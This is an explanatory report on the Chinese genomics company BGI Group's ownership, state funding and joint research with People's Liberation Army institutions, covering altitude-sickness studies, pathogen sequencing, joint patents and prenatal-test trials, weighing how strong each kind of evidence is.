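# BGI Group's research ties to the Chinese military

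## What is BGI, and how is it connected to the Chinese state and military?

BGI Group is a genomics company based in Shenzhen, in southern China. Genomics is the study of all of an organism's genes, and its basic tool is sequencing, which reads the order of the chemical units, or bases, along a DNA molecule. By comparing many people's sequences, researchers can work out which genes are associated with which traits and diseases. BGI sequences DNA for universities and health systems and sells medical tests, and an affiliate builds the sequencing machines.

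Since at least 2010, BGI scientists have also worked with hospitals, universities and institutes of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, on subjects including altitude sickness, tests for pathogens, prenatal testing and supercomputing. BGI describes the work as academic and denies that the military controls it. US officials and lawmakers cite the work among their reasons for restricting the company. Most of the public record comes from two Reuters investigations, *China gene firm providing worldwide COVID tests worked with Chinese military* (Needham, 2021) and a longer one on prenatal tests, which the Taipei Times carried in July 2021.

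### A family of companies

Four scientists founded the Beijing Genomics Institute in 1999 as a non-profit so that China could join the international project to map the human genome. It grew large after 2010. That year, according to Reuters' *COVID opens new doors for China's gene giant* (2020), the state-run China Development Bank lent it $1.5 billion, part of which it spent on 128 sequencing machines from Illumina, an American manufacturer. In 2013 it bought Complete Genomics, a Californian competitor of Illumina, for $118 million, and two years later it launched its own sequencers.

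"BGI" now covers several companies, and it matters which one a claim is about. BGI Group is the parent. BGI Genomics, its testing and sequencing-services company, has traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange since 2017. MGI Tech makes the sequencing machines. Sources disagree about when MGI separated from BGI Group. Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, says it was spun off in 2016, while BioCentury's *MGI divests Complete Genomics as Biosecure looms* (2026) treats BGI Group as its parent until 2022, when MGI listed in Shanghai. MGI took over Complete Genomics in 2018. Complete Genomics (2026) announced in February that Swiss Rockets, a Swiss life-sciences group, had agreed to buy it, subject to approval by MGI's shareholders. According to Dou's *Chinese Gene Sequencing Firm MGI to Sell US Unit to Swiss Rockets*, the price was $50 million and the sale was meant to avoid geopolitical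 risk.

MGI's chief scientific officer has called the company "completely different" from BGI and independent of it. The two are legally separate, but Wang Jian, BGI's co-founder and chairman, also chairs MGI and controls it under Chinese company law. Kharon also found that BGI Genomics and its subsidiaries were MGI's largest customers in 2022. US agencies name the companies individually. *3 Chinese genomics companies strongly oppose US blacklisting* (Ma, 2026) reports that Washington listed BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech separately when it banned imports from them in October 2026 over alleged forced labour, not military ties. All three reject the allegation.

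### Who owns BGI, and who pays for it?

BGI has long described itself as private, and for a time it responded to American accusations by saying that it had no Chinese government capital at all. That claim is hard to reconcile with the stakes that the Shenzhen city government and Beijing's largest state investment vehicle took in BGI in 2014, which the Taipei Times article records. Reuters' *Chinese state fund invests in gene firm BGI* (2021) reported that a fund under the State Development and Investment Corporation, which the central government wholly owns, also paid about $31 million for shares in BGI's subsidiary BGI Genomics.

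That purchase was for a third of one per cent of BGI Genomics. The company replied that a shareholder of this size might not be able to appoint even one director. The reply is fair on the question of control, because two private companies associated with BGI Group controlled 45 per cent.

The most detailed study of the ownership is *China, Biotechnology, and BGI* (2024), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Researchers extracted 445 related companies, institutes, branches and banks from five disclosure documents of BGI Genomics and MGI Tech. The main finding is that a majority of the shareholders have direct or indirect ties to the Chinese Communist Party. This majority is by number of shareholders, not by shares held. Of the 27 investors with more than 0.05 per cent of BGI Genomics' publicly traded stock, 11 are state-affiliated and together hold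 about 10 per cent, while seven are insiders or BGI affiliates and hold about 48 per cent. At MGI, Wang Jian alone has 46.8 per cent of the common stock, while eight entities under CITIC, a state-owned conglomerate, have 6.6 per cent of the public shareholding. "State-linked" is also a broad label that includes, for example, an affiliate of a listed brokerage in which provincial government bodies own 29.3 per cent.

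CSET's researchers acknowledge that owning shares "does not necessarily translate to control". They base their case on the whole pattern, much of which involves government guidance funds. These investment funds are meant both to earn a return and to advance industrial policy. A government sponsor typically provides 20 to 30 per cent of the capital, and private or state investors provide the rest. CSET found several guidance fund managers among the shareholders of both companies, including Shenzhen Capital Group, which is state-owned and runs guidance funds for the city. There is also an overlap in personnel. Xu Xun, an executive director of BGI Group, is also executive director of the national gene bank's database, and Mei Yonghong, an executive vice president, was mayor of a city in Shandong before he joined in 2015.

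BGI Group (2024) answered that CSET had distorted public financial information and "mistakenly claimed that BGI is government controlled". The company called itself private, "held by its founders and executives", and compared its Chinese institutional investors to the American state and federal funds that buy shares on US exchanges. The comparison fits pension and mutual funds well, but it fits guidance funds less well because their managers are explicitly told to serve state policy. By CSET's figures, the founders' camp holds the controlling block of shares, and the state is a backer with several channels of influence. The investors in question are holding companies, city funds and brokerages, so their stakes are not evidence about BGI's ties to the PLA.

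The China National GeneBank ties BGI to the state more closely than the shares do. BGI runs the bank, a government-funded store of about 20 million plant, animal and human samples that has been housed at BGI's headquarters since 2016. One of the bank's official aims is to "safeguard national security in bioinformatics", according to Defense One's *Weaponizing Biotech* (2019). The headquarters also house at least four government-designated laboratories that receive state funding. BGI says this money goes to research, not operations.

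Private ownership may be weaker evidence of BGI's independence from the state than the company implies. A 2017 Chinese law requires all organisations in the country, whoever owns them, to assist national intelligence efforts. Anna Puglisi, who was the US government's counterintelligence officer for East Asia until 2020 and then joined CSET, told Reuters that the state "can really compel" companies to work with it. BGI says that the authorities have never asked it for data from its prenatal tests for national security purposes, and that it has never provided any. The law allows Beijing to demand BGI's help, but because it applies equally to every Chinese firm, it is not evidence that Beijing has done so.

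### The military partners

Four PLA institutions appear repeatedly in the joint research. One is the Third Military Medical University, now the Army Medical University, a medical school in Chongqing that has a prenatal clinic and houses the PLA's laboratory for high-altitude medicine. Another is the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, the PLA's leading medical research institute, which shares a patent with BGI on a test for respiratory pathogens. A third, the PLA General Hospital in Beijing, is prominent in Chinese research on the genetics of deafness and signed a research agreement with BGI in 2010.

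The National University of Defense Technology, in Hunan, answers directly to the Central Military Commission, which is led by Xi Jinping and runs China's armed forces. The university developed the Tianhe-2 supercomputer, on which BGI has processed genetic data. The US Commerce Department says it restricts exports to the university because the supercomputer is used to simulate nuclear explosions. BGI says it uses Tianhe-2 on a commercial basis.

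The three medical institutions treat civilians as well as soldiers, and their staff publish ordinary science. Kania and VornDick (2019), in *China's Military Biotech Frontier*, counted at least fourteen Chinese trials of the gene-editing technique CRISPR, most of them for cancer, and found that PLA medical institutions took part in five. An obstetrician at a PLA university who publishes on her pregnant patients in a European genetics journal is doing what a colleague at a civilian hospital would do. A shared paper is therefore hard to interpret, because an author's military address identifies the employer but not the purpose of the research.

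The same institutions also do military work. In a 2016 dissertation on enhancing human performance, a doctoral researcher at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences described CRISPR as one of three main technologies that might make troops more effective. Defense One reported on the dissertation but did not connect it to BGI. Judging whether a particular study is military requires looking at its subject, its funders and the reason its authors give for doing it.

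### Military-civil fusion

American officials tend to read such studies in light of military-civil fusion, China's policy of having military and civilian institutions share resources and technology, which they see as a route for civilian science to reach the PLA. The Pentagon has called BGI "a military-civil fusion contributor to the Chinese defense industrial base", a description that BGI Group (2026) quoted and rejected. When the Commerce Department restricted exports to further BGI units in March 2023, it cited a significant risk that genetic data would be diverted to military programmes, according to WorldECR (2023). In these statements, the two departments alleged a contribution and a risk, but not that the PLA controls the company.

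China's foreign ministry openly defends military-civil fusion. It told Needham that Washington had "wantonly misinterpreted and smeared" a programme meant to coordinate economic growth with national defence. The ministry called this "customary international practice" and said the United States had pursued military-civil fusion for more than a century. The comparison has some basis, as Kania and VornDick themselves note that Chinese military researchers have closely followed American programmes, including the biotechnology office of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The two governments broadly agree on what the policy does but disagree on whether it should concern other countries.

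Xi's strategy to integrate civilian and military research does not fully explain BGI's conduct, because BGI was already working with the military. BGI signed its agreement with the PLA General Hospital in 2010 and started work with the Third Military Medical University that August. Needham dates Xi's promotion of the strategy to 2016. The policy may have widened the existing collaboration or brought in money.

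### How the ties came to light

In August 2019, Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Wilson VornDick, a consultant, wrote in Defense One that there "appear to be links" between BGI's research and the PLA's, chiefly through the National University of Defense Technology. In a second article that October, they cited co-authored papers, including a review of software for designing CRISPR experiments, and a former professor who was still affiliated with the military university and also held a post at BGI. They called the collaboration "hardly unexpected but nonetheless noteworthy".

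For the first Reuters review, published on 30 January 2021, Needham examined more than 40 public documents and papers in Chinese and English, including patent filings. She found about a dozen joint patents, a PLA funding acknowledgement and four BGI researchers with a second affiliation at the National University of Defense Technology. Kania told her that the pattern was a "reasonable concern to raise". BGI replied that the collaboration was "for academic purposes only".

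For the July review, Reuters examined more than 100 documents, from research papers to marketing material, to find out what data BGI's prenatal tests capture and how the company and the military had worked on them. Its reporters also interviewed more than two dozen scientists and experts in genetic law, and four women who had taken the test. BGI called the report "factually incorrect" and denied developing the test with the military, according to Global Times' *China's gene giant says prenatal test not developed in partnership with military* (2021).

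Both reviews relied heavily on public material, so their findings are easy to check but cannot cover what the partners chose not to publish. Needham also does not compare the joint papers with BGI's total output, so readers cannot tell whether military work was a large or small part of the company's research. She wrote that the documents "neither contradict nor support" the suspicion that most troubled US officials, that BGI gathers foreigners' genetic data for China. CSET's *Don’t Underestimate China’s Military-Civil Fusion Efforts* was less careful, citing the same Reuters report as revealing a collaboration that was "likely providing" the military with foreign genetic data. The documents show the collaboration, but the claim about foreign data is an inference.

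### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The table ranks the five kinds of link found in the documents from strongest to weakest, based on how much deliberate commitment each required from the two institutions and how close it comes to an explicit military purpose.

| Kind of evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open | An instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military funding line | A military programme supported the study | Who paid for BGI's part, and what the PLA did with the results | A 2020 paper on altitude sickness in monkeys, funded as one of the PLA's "key projects of military science and technology" (Needham) |
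| Joint laboratory | The institutions had a standing arrangement | Who directed the work, and whether it went beyond patient care | BGI's laboratory at the Third Military Medical University (Taipei Times) |
| Joint patent | Both institutions hold legal rights in an invention | Whether either of them used it | The 2015 patent on a respiratory pathogen test (Needham) |
| Dual affiliation | One researcher gave both institutions as an address | Whether the post was active, honorary or out of date | Four BGI researchers at the National University of Defense Technology (Needham) |
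| Shared authorship | Staff of both contributed to a paper | The purpose, the money and each side's share of the work | At least a dozen studies of prenatal tests (Taipei Times) |

The order of the middle rows is debatable. A patent legally identifies its owners, whereas a "joint laboratory" can be anything from a staffed building to a partnership in name only. Dual affiliations rank low because they can become outdated. Three papers list Chen Weijun, BGI's chief infectious disease scientist, as affiliated with the Academy of Military Medical Sciences, but BGI says he has had no affiliation there since 2012.

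Liang Zhiqing, an obstetrician at the Third Military Medical University, published a paper with BGI researchers on a blood test for pregnant women at the university's own clinic. The sequencing was done in the joint laboratory, and the state funded the study as a "Military Medicine Innovation Project". Together, the shared authorship, laboratory and funding are stronger evidence of military ties than any one of them alone, though the subject of the research still matters.

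## What did the joint research on altitude sickness do?

People who climb quickly from the plains to more than about 2,500 metres often fall ill because the air pressure is too low to supply the body with enough oxygen, a condition called hypobaric hypoxia. Its most common result is acute mountain sickness, which causes headache, nausea and dizziness. In severe cases the brain swells, which can be fatal. The accepted way to prevent this is to climb slowly.

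BGI and the Third Military Medical University published two studies on altitude sickness together. The first, from 2017, tracked changes in the blood of young men who went to high altitude. The second, published online in December 2019 and in print the next month, tested two drugs on monkeys.

### Why the PLA studies altitude

About a quarter of China lies above 3,000 metres. Its highland border is the longest in the world and includes the frontier with India, where Chinese and Indian soldiers fought in 2020. *Military medicine in China* (2014) calls altitude research the "strong point" of the country's military medicine.

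Major General Gao Yuqi heads the university's PLA laboratory for high-altitude medicine. He and four colleagues wrote in *A hypothesis study on a four-period prevention model for high altitude disease* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) that altitude disease was "the main reason for reduced combat effectiveness" among soldiers on the plateau and influenced the results of war there. They cited rates of 30 to 90 per cent among people who take no precautions. The paper proposes a programme of care for Han Chinese soldiers from the lowlands that runs from selection to their return home. The first step is to choose less susceptible soldiers, and Gao and his colleagues hoped that genes might eventually provide a measurable test of susceptibility. They recommended drugs for emergencies in which the army cannot wait for soldiers to acclimatise.

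None of the five authors worked for BGI, and the paper contains no experiment. It is good evidence of what Gao's laboratory wanted from altitude research, but no evidence of BGI's motives.

In 2012, the Academy of Military Medical Sciences launched a four-year effort to help troops adapt to the Tibetan plateau. According to Needham and Jacobsen (2021), in the Reuters report *Monkey-brain study with link to China's military roils top European university*, the plan for this work described BGI as working with Gao's laboratory to test soldiers arriving in Tibet and identify genes linked to altitude sickness. The plan also gave a political reason for the work, saying that preventing the illness helped to "manage border areas where ethnic minorities gather".

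The plan, which a PLA institute wrote and which had soldiers as its subjects, is the clearest sign of a military purpose in BGI's altitude research. It shows what was intended, but Reuters does not report how many soldiers BGI tested or whether the PLA ever used a genetic result to decide whom to send. In 2015 the Chinese military's news service credited Gao's research with directly improving the ability of rapid-advance troops to train and fight on the plateau, but as Reuters relays it, that claim is about Gao's work in general.

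### The 2017 study of young men

*IL-10 Dysregulation in Acute Mountain Sickness Revealed by Transcriptome Analysis* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) examined why some people fall ill at altitude while others on the same journey stay well. The researchers recruited ten healthy men aged 20 to 23 who had never been at high altitude. A bus took them from 1,300 to 5,300 metres over 72 hours, with a day's stop at 3,000 metres. The researchers drew blood before the ascent and again after three days at altitude. The men filled in a daily questionnaire, the Lake Louise score, on which a total of three or more, including a headache, counts as acute mountain sickness. Five of the ten fell ill.

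The team then sequenced the RNA in the blood samples to see which genes were active, since cells copy a gene into RNA when they use it. In the men who fell ill, many of the genes whose activity changed were involved in immunity and inflammation, but such genes did not stand out in the men who stayed well. The gene for IL-10, a protein that reduces inflammation, became less active in the sick men. The number of altered RNA transcripts in each group is uncertain, because the paper's abstract gives 1,164 for the sick men and 1,322 for the healthy ones, while the results section reverses the two figures.

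The researchers checked the IL-10 result in 22 other men, who travelled by train from 300 to 3,658 metres in about 48 hours. IL-10 fell significantly in the 12 who became ill but not in the ten who stayed well. Across all 22, men with a larger fall tended to have worse symptoms (r = −0.52, p = 0.013). Changes in IL-10 therefore account for roughly a quarter of the variation in symptom scores (r² = 0.27).

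The study is small, with 32 subjects, all young men. It cannot show whether a fall in IL-10 causes the sickness or results from it. The researchers suggested that IL-10 might work as a preventive treatment, but called for further studies that include women, older people and residents of high altitudes.

BGI helped design the study as well as running the sequencing machines. Four of the eleven authors worked at BGI, and Liu, Chen and colleagues list two of them, including its chairman Wang Jian, as corresponding authors alongside Gao. The paper identifies the study's three designers only by initials. They are Wang, one of two BGI researchers named Liang, and one of two researchers named Gao at the PLA laboratory. Needham described the study as designed by Wang, which is correct about his role but omits the military co-designer.

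The paper describes the men as volunteers and does not give their occupation. Needham and Jacobsen write that BGI's research with Gao involved soldiers in Tibet and Xinjiang, and some details of the paper fit that account. One author worked at a PLA hospital in Xinjiang, and the men kept to a "regimented" daily life at altitude. But the team deposited its raw data in a public database that any laboratory can use, which supports BGI's description of the work as academic.

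### The monkey study

For *Neuroprotectants attenuate hypobaric hypoxia-induced brain injuries in cynomolgus monkeys* (2019), Zhang, Chen and colleagues wanted an animal whose brain reacts to altitude much as a human brain does. Rats develop the dangerous brain swelling only if they also exercise to exhaustion, and mice only if the ascent is extremely fast. The researchers also considered the existing drugs unsatisfactory, because the drugs have side effects and doctors dispute how well they work. They justified the research by citing the more than 35 million people who travel to high regions each year for tourism, sport or work.

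The researchers randomly divided 24 male macaques into four groups of six. One group stayed at the laboratory's altitude of 320 metres. The researchers put the other three in a chamber and lowered the air pressure in stages, pausing for 50 minutes each at the equivalent of 3,000, 4,500 and 6,000 metres, then holding it at the equivalent of 7,500 metres for 48 hours. One of these groups received no drug, one received the hormone progesterone, and one received TRIOL, a synthetic compound similar to a steroid that the body makes to protect nerve cells. The researchers first gave both drugs before the ascent, so the experiment tested prevention more than cure.

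Two hours after the monkeys reached 7,500 metres, observers scored the animals' movement without knowing which treatment each had received. The researchers killed the animals at the end of the experiment and examined their brains.

| Group | Movement score (0 is normal, 18 is no movement) | Water content of the brain | Injured neurons in the frontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, 320 m | 0 | 76.16% | 1.4% |
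| 7,500 m, no drug | 14 to 18 | 76.71% | 21.1% |
| 7,500 m, progesterone | 10 to 14 | 76.12% | 7.5% |
| 7,500 m, TRIOL | 10 to 14 | 76.28% | 6.7% |

Both drugs cut the share of injured neurons by about two-thirds and kept brain water, a measure of swelling, close to normal. But the neuron counts come from only four or five animals per group, and the difference in brain water, though statistically significant, was about half a percentage point. The treated monkeys were still ill, and half of them vomited, although they could sit up and keep their balance, and several ate normally or took a few steps.

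BGI contributed mainly to the genetic part of the study. The team sequenced RNA from white blood cells at successive altitudes and from the brain at the end. In the untreated monkeys' blood, 5,174 genes changed their activity at some stage. The changes peaked at 6,000 metres and then partly subsided, probably because the animals were acclimatising. The HIF-1 pathway, a well-known set of genes that responds to lack of oxygen, played a central part, as in earlier research. The team also found a prominent role for the vitamin D receptor, which earlier altitude studies had not reported.

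In the brain, the activity of 2,992 genes differed between the untreated monkeys and the controls. Genes that promote new blood vessels became more active, while many that help cells produce energy from oxygen became less active. Progesterone wholly or partly reversed 82 per cent of the changes and TRIOL 78 per cent. The two drugs seem to work differently. Progesterone increased the activity of genes involved in making red blood cells, which carry oxygen. TRIOL reduced the activity of genes that respond to glutamate, a signalling chemical that can kill neurons in excess. In a separate test on rat neurons, TRIOL limited the surge of calcium that glutamate causes.

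The researchers did not measure the monkeys' blood oxygen or blood pressure, and they warned that humans might react differently. The results support further testing of the two drugs, but neither is close to being ready for an army to issue.

### Who did the work, and who paid?

Gao designed the monkey study with Guojie Zhang, a biologist who worked for both BGI and the University of Copenhagen, and Yan Guangmei, a pharmacologist at Sun Yat-sen University, a civilian university in Guangzhou. Staff from Gao's laboratory and Sun Yat-sen ran the chamber experiments. BGI researchers managed the sequencing and did much of the analysis. BGI's founders, Wang Jian and Yang Huanming, are credited with supplying materials or analytical tools. According to Needham, Yang had also been a professor at the military partner, the Third Military Medical University, for almost two decades.

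The drug also had a possible commercial use. Guangzhou Cellprotek, a pharmaceutical company that employed one of the paper's authors, supplied the TRIOL. A US patent, *Neuro-protective agents and uses thereof* (2020), describes TRIOL and related compounds as possible treatments for altitude sickness.

The PLA was one of seven funders. Its two grants, from a programme for key projects in military science and technology, went to Gao. The other six funders were civilian programmes, including the National Natural Science Foundation of China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and science schemes in Guangdong province. The funding statement gives no amounts. It shows that the military supported Gao's part in the study, but not that any PLA money reached BGI.

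### The Copenhagen affair

The first version of the paper also thanked two Danish foundations, Lundbeck and Carlsberg. Lundbeck, which mainly funds brain research, noticed the credit and told Guojie Zhang in 2021 that it had not supported the work. Carlsberg had given him a fellowship worth about $623,000 in 2016, but it too said it had not paid for this study. Zhang called the credits a mistake and said he had spent none of either grant on the project. In March 2021 the journal published an *Author Correction* that removed the two names as "unrelated to this study" but kept the PLA grants on the list.

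The foundations and the university learned of the PLA's involvement through this error. On 18 November 2021, Needham and Jacobsen publicly reported that Zhang had worked with the Chinese military without disclosing it to the university. The university confirmed that it had not known, but it also confirmed Zhang's defence that it did not require researchers to report their co-authors. The first page of the paper lists the PLA laboratory and the PLA grants, so Zhang had not hidden the connection from readers.

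The university had reasons to take the report seriously. It was BGI's largest international research partner by number of papers, it hosted more than two dozen BGI-funded doctoral researchers, and BGI's European headquarters was on its campus. Denmark's intelligence service had warned universities that May about being drawn unwittingly into foreign military research. The university said that its only funding for the study was Zhang's salary. His team had analysed the genetic data but had not taken part in the animal experiments, and the student who worked with him was in China and employed by BGI.

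BGI told Reuters that the study "was not carried out for military purposes". The Chinese Academy of Sciences had helped fund the study, and Zhang also ran a laboratory there. When the study came out, according to Reuters, the academy said that brain damage and deaths from altitude had severely hindered "national defence construction" on the Tibetan plateau, and that the study had both defence and civilian benefits. Both statements can be true if BGI was speaking only of its own motives, but the academy's statement strongly suggests that someone involved had a military use in mind.

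The university defended Zhang in *Comment on article* (2021), a statement issued on 1 December. Katrine Krogh Andersen, the dean of science, and Niels Kroer, the head of biology, said that he was "not under any kind of scrutiny" and had followed the rules in force at the time. They called the study basic research, published openly after peer review. The statement did not discuss the PLA's funding or what the PLA might do with the results. The university had already told Reuters that it expected a national review to produce new rules on research partnerships.

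### Did the research "enhance" soldiers?

Needham discussed the altitude research alongside a warning about genetic research meant to enhance soldiers' mental or physical strength. The warning came from a US government panel chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive. She also wrote that BGI had worked on PLA projects to make Han Chinese people less susceptible to altitude sickness. A reader could easily conclude that BGI was helping to alter soldiers' genes.

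Both studies measured gene activity, and neither edited any genes. The drugs did change which genes were active in the monkeys, but TRIOL has a half-life of only half an hour, so the researchers had to give it repeatedly. At best, the treated monkeys were less disabled than the untreated ones, and neither drug made an animal fitter than normal.

A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. A drug that let troops go straight to the plateau and fight would be a military advantage, and Gao's 2018 paper discusses drugs for that situation. Choosing soldiers by their genes could also produce a force better suited to altitude. According to Needham, the military university was looking for genes related to altitude sickness about a decade before her 2021 article, so that the PLA could screen for susceptible soldiers. But protecting soldiers from an illness, or selecting those least likely to get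 it, is ordinary military medicine, and is "enhancement" only in the sense that giving them malaria tablets is.

The monkey paper proposes only drugs as treatments. One could still worry that research of this kind will eventually identify genes worth editing, since the paper reports changes in the activity of EPAS1 and EGLN1, two genes associated with adaptation to altitude in highland peoples. Those associations, however, had been public since 2010.

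### How unusual is this research?

The US Army does very similar work. In *Transcriptomic signatures of severe acute mountain sickness during rapid ascent*, Yang, Gautam and colleagues (2025) took blood from 18 volunteers before and after a day on the summit of Pikes Peak in Colorado, at 4,300 metres, and from ten others who spent a day at the same simulated altitude in a chamber. Five people in each group became severely ill. Like the 2017 BGI study, this one compared gene activity in people who fell ill and people who did not. It also looked for genes that could predict, from a blood sample taken at sea level, who would become ill. In the chamber group, one gene perfectly separated the volunteers who became ill from those who did not, but that test used only nine samples.

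Four of the five authors worked at US Army research institutes, an Army medical programme paid for the study, and one of the journal's reviewers worked at an Indian defence laboratory. The authors cited the 2017 finding on IL-10 but could not confirm it because they did not detect the gene's activity in their samples. They suggested that differences in the volunteers, the altitude and the speed of ascent might explain such disagreements.

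The comparison helps BGI by showing that armies openly publish this kind of research and that it need not be sinister. But it also weakens BGI's denial of a military purpose, because the US Army funds altitude research in the expectation of sending soldiers to high places, and the PLA has the same reason. BGI told Reuters that its work with the military university was meant to understand the health risks for everyone who travels to or works at high altitude. That describes the two papers fairly, but those people include the soldiers Gao's laboratory exists to serve.

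BGI and the PLA have each studied the effects of altitude without the other. *Transcriptome and Network Changes in Climbers at Extreme Altitudes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2012) lists Wang Jian, Yang Huanming and Guojie Zhang among its authors and no military institution. For *EPAS1 and VEGFA gene variants are related to the symptoms* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2020), researchers at the Third Military Medical University recruited 604 young Han men and flew them to above 3,700 metres. That paper lists no BGI author. The PLA could therefore study the genetics of altitude sickness without BGI, although BGI's sequencing and analysis were a substantial part of the two joint studies.

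Both joint papers appeared before Reuters began reporting on BGI's military ties in 2021. BGI has continued to study altitude since then, and in January 2025 BGI (2025) announced a paper from a team led by its research arm on how high-altitude mountaineering affects the immune system and metabolism. The subject alone does not make either that study or the 2012 study of climbers military.

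## What joint work on pathogens, prenatal tests and supercomputing is documented?

The altitude studies have the most obvious military use of all the joint research. Most of the rest concerns work useful to any large hospital, such as infection tests and prenatal tests. BGI also worked with the National University of Defense Technology on software to speed up genome analysis.

### Sequencing outbreaks

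BGI worked with the PLA on infectious disease years before its 2010 agreement with the PLA General Hospital. In May 2003, during the SARS epidemic, BGI and an institute of the Academy of Military Medical Sciences published the complete genome of a virus sample from the lung of a patient who died in Beijing. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Chinese scientists on killers in SARS virus* (2003), the military academy supplied the samples, and BGI was trying to sequence ten of them. The team compared its genome with four from the United States, Canada and Hong Kong and found 31 differences in the virus's variable proteins. Yang Huanming, then BGI's director, said this variability would make a vaccine very hard to produce, but he expected the sequence to help scientists develop tests and drugs.

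Researchers from the same military institute helped study the German E. coli outbreak of 2011, which infected more than 3,000 people and killed more than 40. Rohde, Qin and colleagues (2011), in *Open-Source Genomic Analysis of Shiga-Toxin–Producing E. coli O104:H4*, sequenced bacteria from a 16-year-old girl in Hamburg. They had a draft genome three days after the DNA arrived and put it in the public domain so that other scientists could work on it. Five days after the release, they published DNA sequences for a test specific to the strain. The bacterium belonged to a known family of gut pathogens and had acquired genes for a dangerous toxin and for antibiotic resistance.

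Two of the authors, Cui Yujun and Yang Ruifu, listed both BGI and the military institute as affiliations. Their co-authors included German and British scientists, and the funders were civilian bodies in China and Europe.

Plague is a more sensitive subject because of its history as a biological weapon. *Historical variations in mutation rate in an epidemic pathogen, Yersinia pestis*, by Cui, Yu and colleagues, is a study of the plague bacterium's evolutionary history. It compared 133 genomes from China and elsewhere and used 2,326 single-letter differences to work out how the strains are related. At least two of the co-authors had given BGI addresses on the E. coli paper.

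The academy also helped BGI develop a field test for Ebola during the West African outbreak. The test uses a liquid that changes colour in the presence of the virus's genetic material, and PLA scientists helped to synthesise the liquid. A BGI spokeswoman said in the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen company develops kit to test for Ebola virus, report says* that the company had a kit so soon because it had been working on Ebola with military research institutes for years. A military institute was already using the kit to screen some suspected patients from Africa while BGI waited for regulators to approve mass production. In 2021, however, BGI told Needham that it "strongly rejects any accusations about links with the PLA".

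### The joint patents

Needham found that BGI held a dozen patents jointly with the Third Military Medical University, the Academy of Military Medical Sciences and PLA hospitals. The patents cover tests that screen for genomes linked to disease. The best known, granted to BGI and the academy in 2015, is for a low-cost kit that detects respiratory pathogens, including SARS and other coronaviruses. This patent attracted attention because BGI had since sold millions of COVID-19 tests abroad.

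The patent documents list BGI's Chen Weijun as an inventor. BGI replied that his affiliation with the academy had ended by 2012, which implies that he once had a post there. But patents often take years to be granted, so Chen could have done some of the work before he left.

BGI also said that its COVID-19 test did not use the patented method, which is plausible. *Genomic characterisation and epidemiology of 2019 novel coronavirus* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020), on which Chen was a senior author, describes a test designed from the new virus's own genome. A 2015 patent could not have included that sequence. But a patent can cover a technique as well as a target, so confirming BGI's claim would require comparing the commercial kit with the patent.

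According to the same paper, BGI collected samples from four of the nine patients studied, the first on 26 December 2019. The genomes were more than 99.98 per cent identical, a sign that the virus had only recently begun infecting people. Needham reports that Chen took samples from a military hospital in Wuhan. PLA hospitals treat civilians, and the study's funders were civilian, so the location is weak evidence of military research.

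### Is any of this weapons work?

In all the pathogen research described above, BGI and its partners detected or sequenced microbes that occur in nature. A weapons programme would also need to choose or alter a pathogen, grow it in quantity and find a way to deliver it. Genome sequences could help with the first step, but they also help people who make vaccines and tests, and the SARS and E. coli genomes were published for anyone to use.

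US advisers expressed fears mainly about human DNA. In October 2020 the panel chaired by Eric Schmidt warned that an adversary might use artificial intelligence to find genetic weaknesses in a population, then engineer a pathogen to exploit them. It urged the government to "take a more aggressive public posture regarding BGI", citing the company's links to the Chinese state and its store of genomic data. A month later the Commerce Department proposed export controls on gene-editing software, saying it could help create biological weapons.

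Elsa Kania told Needham that the Chinese military had promoted research on brain science, gene editing and artificial genomes that might be applied to future bioweapons, but that such weapons were not technically feasible as of January 2021. She was describing the military's broad interests. None of BGI's joint papers or patents, as Needham describes them, involves designing a pathogen to attack people with particular genes.

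### Trials of the prenatal test

From about the tenth week of pregnancy, a woman's blood contains enough DNA from the placenta to reveal some abnormalities in the fetus. BGI's NIFTY test sequences this DNA together with the woman's own. A fetus with Down's syndrome has an extra copy of chromosome 21, so the laboratory finds slightly more fragments from that chromosome than expected. By July 2021 more than 8 million women had taken BGI's prenatal tests.

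BGI and PLA institutions had by then published at least a dozen joint studies of the prenatal tests, according to the Reuters investigation in the Taipei Times. The researchers tried out or improved the tests, or analysed the resulting data. Lu Yanping, head of obstetrics at the PLA General Hospital, was working on a prenatal test for deafness and Down's syndrome. In April 2011 she and BGI began a clinical trial of NIFTY on 3,000 women at the hospital's clinic.

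At least five of the studies came from the Third Military Medical University in Chongqing, where BGI had the joint laboratory and Liang Zhiqing held the "Military Medicine Innovation Project" grant. But the patients were pregnant women at an ordinary prenatal clinic, and the studies' immediate purpose was to find fetal abnormalities.

BGI and the university ran conferences on improving what they called "population quality". From 2011 the PLA was also closely involved in a foundation to prevent birth defects, whose leader had been a key figure in carrying out the one-child policy. A BGI executive was among the experts at the foundation's first meeting, where attendees heard that birth defects harm "the quality of the country's population and manpower". The meeting approved a plan to promote screening for 48 genetic and metabolic diseases. One can object to this way of talking about children,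 but the reference to manpower is weak evidence that the screening had a military aim, since China's civilian authorities also wanted fewer birth defects.

Reuters said BGI had developed the test "in collaboration with" the military. BGI says it developed the test without military support, according to Fierce Biotech's *BGI Genomics accused of partnering with Chinese military to harvest DNA data*. Reuters does not show that the PLA invented the test, and Lu's trial used one that already existed. But trials are a normal part of developing a medical test, and a trial on 3,000 women is a substantial contribution, so BGI's denial holds only if "develop" means something close to "invent".

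### How BGI reused 141,000 tests

A single NIFTY test reads a small part of a woman's genome, enough to count chromosomes but not to reveal much about her other traits. If researchers combine many thousands of tests, they can fill gaps in one woman's data with data from others who carry the same genetic variants. BGI already had the data, so it didn't have to pay to recruit volunteers.

In a 2018 paper in Cell, BGI researchers and foreign colleagues combined data from about 141,000 prenatal tests of Chinese women. It was the largest study of Chinese population genetics at the time. They found genetic variants associated with height, body mass index and twin pregnancy. The blood samples also contained viral DNA, which the researchers used to estimate how common infections such as hepatitis B were.

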